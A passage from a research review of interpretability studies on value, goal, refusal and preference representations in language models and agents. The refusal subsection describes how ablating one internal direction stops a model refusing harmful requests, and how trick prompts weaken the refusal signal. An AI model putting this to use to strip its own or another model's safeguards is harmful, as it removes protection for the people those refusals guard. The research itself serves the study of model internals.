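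### Value in one per cent of the neurons

Both axes are directions, which can draw on thousands of entries in a model's state. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, argue that information about reward is concentrated in less than 1% of those entries. If they are right, progress value would nearly have a single location within each layer.

Researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's state whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed the inputs the probe weighted least. The probe's accuracy hardly fell even after they removed more than 99% of the inputs, and they named the remaining ones *value neurons*. They found such neurons in Qwen, Phi and Llama models.

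They also looked for *dopamine neurons*, named after brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is the *temporal-difference error*, the change in value from one step to the next. To measure it, the researchers had a model complete the same partial solution several times and counted how often it succeeded. If adding a paragraph raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, the error is +0.5 (ignoring discounting). They trained a second probe to predict these errors, and it too worked with a small fraction of its inputs. One entry peaked when the model found a key step in a solution and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

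An outside program can use this signal to choose between options. In one experiment, models wrote four candidates for each paragraph of a solution, and the program kept the one with the highest predicted error. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random. Progress value can therefore be turned into option value, but here the program did the comparing, and the models had to write out every option first.

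The value neurons predict a model's success less well than their name suggests. At the end of a question, before the model had written anything, their reading was higher about 67% of the time for a question the model would get right than for one it would get wrong, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 62%, and in the smallest model it did better than the neurons. These early readings may largely reflect how hard a question looks. The neurons predicted better at the end of an answer, where the figure was mostly above 80%.

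Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst layer. Zeroing the same number of random entries left accuracy at 74.6%. In the layer where they compared different kinds of task, accuracy on easier maths problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while factual recall changed by less than four percentage points.

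But a model that lost only its sense of progress might give up too early or fail to check its work. It should not lose nearly all its ability to do maths. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and point to another possible explanation, which is that the value neurons may overlap with entries in the residual stream that have unusually large values. Zeroing those entries could disrupt much of what the model computes, and the damage would probably accumulate more over a long solution than over a short factual answer.

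The same explanation could account for the evidence of transfer. Value neurons identified with different sets of questions overlapped more than chance would predict, and so did those in two models that other researchers had trained from the same base model. If certain entries are large on most inputs, they would be identified as value neurons each time, whether or not they were related to value. The two models' value neurons could also overlap because both models inherited their layout from the base model.

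A probe can work with 1% of a state's entries even when the other 99% also carry the information. Suppose a state has 3,600 entries that all carry the same signal, each with independent random noise three times as large as the signal. Averaging any 36 of them reduces the noise to half the size of the signal, and the average correlates with the signal at about 0.89. To show that value is concentrated, researchers would have to remove the value neurons, train a new probe on the rest and find that it fails.

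Other recent work makes dedicated value neurons more plausible than they once seemed. Interpretability researchers have often assumed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split that activity into simpler features. They used this result to build a method for tracing causal circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour, directly in terms of neurons.

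However, "neuron" usually means a unit inside a feed-forward block, which reads the whole state and adds to it. The value neurons of Xu and colleagues are entries in the state itself. In principle, someone could rotate the axes of that space and adjust the model's weights to match, and the model would give the same outputs with the value signal on different entries. We therefore can't learn much about these entries from evidence about feed-forward neurons. Even if every feed-forward neuron had only one function, thousands of them could share the function of tracking progress.

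A fairer test of localization would identify the feed-forward neurons that write most strongly to the value axis and silence them. If these neurons produce the progress signal, the model's confidence and backtracking should change, but it should still be able to do the individual steps of a problem.

### One signal or several

The value axis and the functional welfare axis could well be the same direction, but their similar effects don't prove it. Raising either one makes a model more confident and less likely to backtrack, and both track success in subjects unrelated to the games that produced them. Jiang and colleagues note that the two sets of findings agree. However, Williams reports that the welfare axis has a similarity of only 0.12 to the main component of the emotion vectors, even though reward falls on the pleasant side of that component and punishment on the unpleasant side.

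The value neurons are harder to relate to the value axis. Most of the experiments on them used layers 2 to 5, whereas in Qwen3-8B the value axis forms only after layer 13 and is almost at right angles to the corresponding directions in earlier layers. Perhaps an early estimate of how hard a question looks feeds into a later estimate of how the attempt is going, but the studies used different models, so they can't show whether this happens.

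To find out, researchers would have to extract all these signals from one model, along with the boundary axis and a preference vector. They could start by measuring the angles between the directions, but interventions would reveal more. For example, researchers could steer along the welfare axis while holding the reading on the value axis fixed. If this still changed how often the model backtracked, the welfare axis would have some influence independent of the value axis.

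A model may tend to prefer tasks it does well, so separating progress from preference requires tasks on which the two differ. Gemma would be a convenient subject because it prefers maths. Researchers could compare competition problems that it nearly always gets wrong with dull tasks that it avoids but does perfectly. A progress signal should be low during the competition problems and high during the dull tasks, and a preference signal should show the opposite pattern. A direction whose reading rose with both preference and success would be a better candidate for a common currency than one that tracked only one of them. It would still have to pass the test that the value axis failed, which is whether raising an option's reading before the choice makes the model more likely to choose it.

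## Evidence for separate goals and values inside networks

Nobody knows exactly what a language model's goals are, so it is hard to tell when researchers have found them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an easier case, a small network that steers an agent through a maze towards a piece of cheese, and concluded that the network had several goals. Researchers have since found separate signals in language models for harm, risk and individual human values. These findings would count against a centralized value representation only if nothing later in the network combines the signals, and few of the studies checked for this.

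### Cheese or the corner

During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze, so the agent could succeed by heading for either the cheese or that corner. Mini and colleagues tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them and went towards the corner in many of the others.

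Three distances in the maze predicted with 82% accuracy whether the agent would go for the cheese. The agent was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even when the walk to it was equally long. Mini and colleagues therefore describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, one of which is activated by nearby cheese. This fits the shard theory of Alex Turner, who supervised the project.

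A single scale could produce much the same behaviour. Suppose the network scores the corner at 5 and the cheese at 10 minus its straight-line distance in squares. It will go for cheese less than five squares away and otherwise head for the corner. An observer would see two goals that switch with the context, although the network compares both on one scale. Straight-line distance is an odd basis for a score, because walls can make nearby cheese slow to reach, but training can produce odd scores.

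About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese.

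Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage could send the agent to a different part of the maze, but the agent often ignored targets far from its usual route to the corner. In mazes of one size, the average probability of each step along the path to a chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. Moving the real cheese gave more control than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in other, unidentified ways.

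The channels resemble the replaceable goal that Wentworth hoped to find, but they represent the cheese's location, not its value. When the researchers patched in a cheese position far from the corner, the agent ignored it, as it often ignored real cheese. So the step that chooses between cheese and corner probably comes after these channels, but the study did not identify it.

The researchers also made a steering vector for each goal. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect. Adding the corner vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Using both vectors at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network represents the two targets separately. However, subtracting the cheese vector often seemed to stop the agent from seeing the cheese, so the agent may still have valued it as much as before.

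### Plans and a useless key

More recent studies of trained agents have revealed more about their plans than about their values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, a linear probe could predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole board.

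The agent extended its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced routes that turned out not to work. The researchers could also steer it by changing the plan. The probes worked about equally well in all three layers, so the plan isn't located in just one of them. Replacing a bad route involves some kind of evaluation, but not necessarily a score, since the agent could drop a blocked route just because its two ends never meet.

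In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, though the model did not store this map linearly. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key.

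The model may have a second goal of reaching the key, which it pursues whenever a key is in view, or it may have only one goal and wrongly expect the key to help. We can't tell which from its behaviour, or from a map of positions, which shows where things are but not what they are for. The timing of the measurement also matters. The model's activity held more information about the map and later moves before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. A researcher who looked for a goal only after the written reasoning might therefore find little more than the next move.

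### Knowing that a request is harmful and refusing it

*HARC* (2026) describes how Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal, one of the clearest choices a language model makes, to a single direction in the model's internal states. They computed this direction as the difference between the model's mean states after harmful and harmless requests. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented how harmful a request was.

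Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They compared a model's state at the last token of the request with its state a few formatting tokens later, at the end of the prompt. At the earlier token, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the later token, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse. Some prompts designed to trick a model into complying weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

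Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and required them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly make a model produce typical refusal words. If so, it would favour "No" regardless of how harmful the model represented the request to be, so only the result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence.

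The same researchers found that the harmfulness direction may differ between kinds of risk, such as different crimes, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Several specific signals may therefore feed one shared signal that affects the choice, roughly as the theory of a central value predicts. But refusal is a yes-or-no decision, so the shared signal doesn't show which of two acceptable tasks the model would rather do.

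In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusal depends on a model's wider moral judgement. The main experiment used the open-weight model OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson patched activity from one request in a pair into the run on the other, but only along directions that carry moral content, and compared the effect with that of an unrestricted patch.

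| Directions patched | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

A single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on signs of harm and on other information outside those directions, but little on the rest of its moral judgement. If so, developers could not reliably predict refusals by monitoring that judgement.

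The evidence is inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe harmful requests in one test. The results also differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions accounted for about 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, and removing the refusal direction lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Refusal and moral judgement may therefore be separate in one model and closely connected in another.

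### Ten values, ten vectors

In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) also looked for separate human values, using the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include achievement, hedonism, security and tradition. For each value, they had GPT-4o write texts that expressed it and matching texts that expressed its opposite. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish a model's states for the two kinds of text, and used the classifier's direction to steer the model.

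Matching the texts mattered because, in the first attempt, the texts about security were full of words like "digital" and "financial", so the classifier could have learned the topic instead of the value. With matched texts, the vectors seemed to capture the right ideas. The achievement vector promoted words like "perseverance", and the hedonism vector promoted words like "indulge". Steering with this method made models' answers reflect the chosen value more often than the other methods tested did, including telling the model to play someone with that value.

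This shows that developers can influence values one at a time, but not that the model stores them separately. Fitting ten classifiers produces ten vectors however the model stores its values, just as fitting one probe to a model's utilities produces one number. To test for separation, researchers could steer along the achievement vector and check whether choices that involve only hedonism stay the same.

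*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of a model's attitude to risk. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of Gemma-2-9B into simpler features, and picked one that seemed to represent caution. They then had the model choose between a fund that tracks the American stock market and safer government bonds. As they strengthened the feature, the probability that the model chose the bonds rose smoothly.

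They also offered the model two projects with exactly the same risk, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. The model still chose the more valuable project when they strengthened the feature. But when they prompted it to be increasingly risk-averse, it eventually chose the worse one. The instruction had also changed the model's activity on other financial topics, including how to evaluate projects.

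The feature therefore seems to change how much weight the model gives to risk, but not to money. It might instead simply attract the model to anything described as safe. The comparison between the two projects can't rule this out, because neither was safer than the other. Researchers could check by raising the expected return on the fund until the model was indifferent again. If the feature changes the weight on risk, strengthening it should increase the extra return the model requires. This test would measure how the model trades risk against return in its choices, but not where or how it applies that tradeoff internally.

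### Directions that reverse during a conversation

All these methods assume that a direction keeps its meaning from one prompt to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Gilg and colleagues found a preference vector. They fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, non-factual answers scored as factual and vice versa. Scores on a direction for ethical answers also reversed.

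The direction might have represented the expected answer instead of the true one, so the researchers fitted a new direction that worked with and without the opposite-day prompt, then tested it on longer conversations. When asked whether it had conscious experiences, the model represented "No" as the factual answer at the start of a conversation about consciousness, but "Yes" later on. Readings for basic science questions stayed much the same.

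The role the model was playing seems to explain much of this. When Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings swung as it changed sides. They changed much less after a story that was clearly fiction. The changes were small in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma and larger in the bigger versions, which suggests that fixed probes may be less reliable on the most capable models.

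The same direction still separated true from false answers about science, so these results don't show that the signal moved to another place in the network. Some answers did move from one side of the direction to the other, and the model's own answers changed too. Before a conversation about chakras, a kind of spiritual energy, it answered 78% of the questions on that subject correctly, and afterwards it answered none correctly. The direction may therefore have represented "true according to the character the model is playing" throughout.

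A value signal could likewise have a fixed location and still give different readings over a conversation. The readings should change if the model's preferences do, as Gemma's do with its persona. They would be misleading only if they changed and the model's choices didn't, or the reverse. A developer would still have to be careful, because a task that scored badly at the start of a conversation might score well later.

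Steering results are a more serious problem for the idea of a fixed scale. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. If this were true of a preference vector, increasing its activation could make a task more attractive at one point and less attractive at another. They studied only a few conversations and did not test a preference vector. Researchers could test one by offering Gemma the same two tasks at the start and end of a long conversation and using the vector to steer its choice both times.

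### Whether a later stage combines the signals

We can't tell whether a network has a centralized value representation just from finding separate signals for harm, risk or achievement. The network has to represent an option's attributes whether it adds them into a score or compares options one attribute at a time.

Mini, Jin and Chen and their colleagues found separate signals but did not look for a stage that combined them into a value. Reblitz-Richardson examined what feeds into a later decision, but that decision was whether to refuse. Two other studies from 2026 come closer to testing for such a stage because they examined choices in which one attribute competes with another.

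Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In some versions, choosing 3 also brought a stated amount of pain. Gemma almost always avoided the painful option, however mild the pain. A model that weighed pain against points might accept slight pain for an extra point but not severe pain, so Gemma showed little sign of making this trade-off, even though probes could detect the intensity of the pain from its internal activity.

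The researchers steered the model along the direction from pain to pleasure at the last token of the prompt. At layer 15, the strongest steering raised its preference for 2 over 3 from about 78% to 90% in one direction and lowered it to 42% in the other. Weak steering had almost no effect. Replacing the whole state at that point with the average for pain or pleasure prompts did not change the preference.

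That could mean that nothing combines pain with points, or Bianco and Shiller may have stopped too early, since they examined only the first 16 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that patching a single layer at the end of the prompt hardly affected the choice until about 40% of the way through the layers. If Gemma-2-9B is similar, the result of any comparison would reach the last token just after the layers Bianco and Shiller examined.

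Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, did find a later stage. They gave Qwen3-4B choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, sometimes with a stated time horizon. In the middle and upper layers, the model's states were ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Over the four tokens that end the user's message and open the model's reply, the states separated into two groups according to whether the model chose the sooner or the later reward.

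The two groups look more like a record of the choice than a value for each reward, much like the decision that Gemma-3-27B seems to store at the end of its prompt. The model also may not have weighed time against money at all. In another test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first option could meet. It picked the later option about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

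To look for a combined value, researchers need a model whose choices depend on both the amount of a reward and its delay. They could find two pairs of rewards where the model is indifferent between the options in each pair, such as $100 now or $150 in a year, and $200 now or $300 in a year. If the model combines amount and delay into a single value, some internal signal should be equal for the two rewards in each pair and higher for the second pair than for the first. A signal that only recorded which reward the model chose would not show this pattern.
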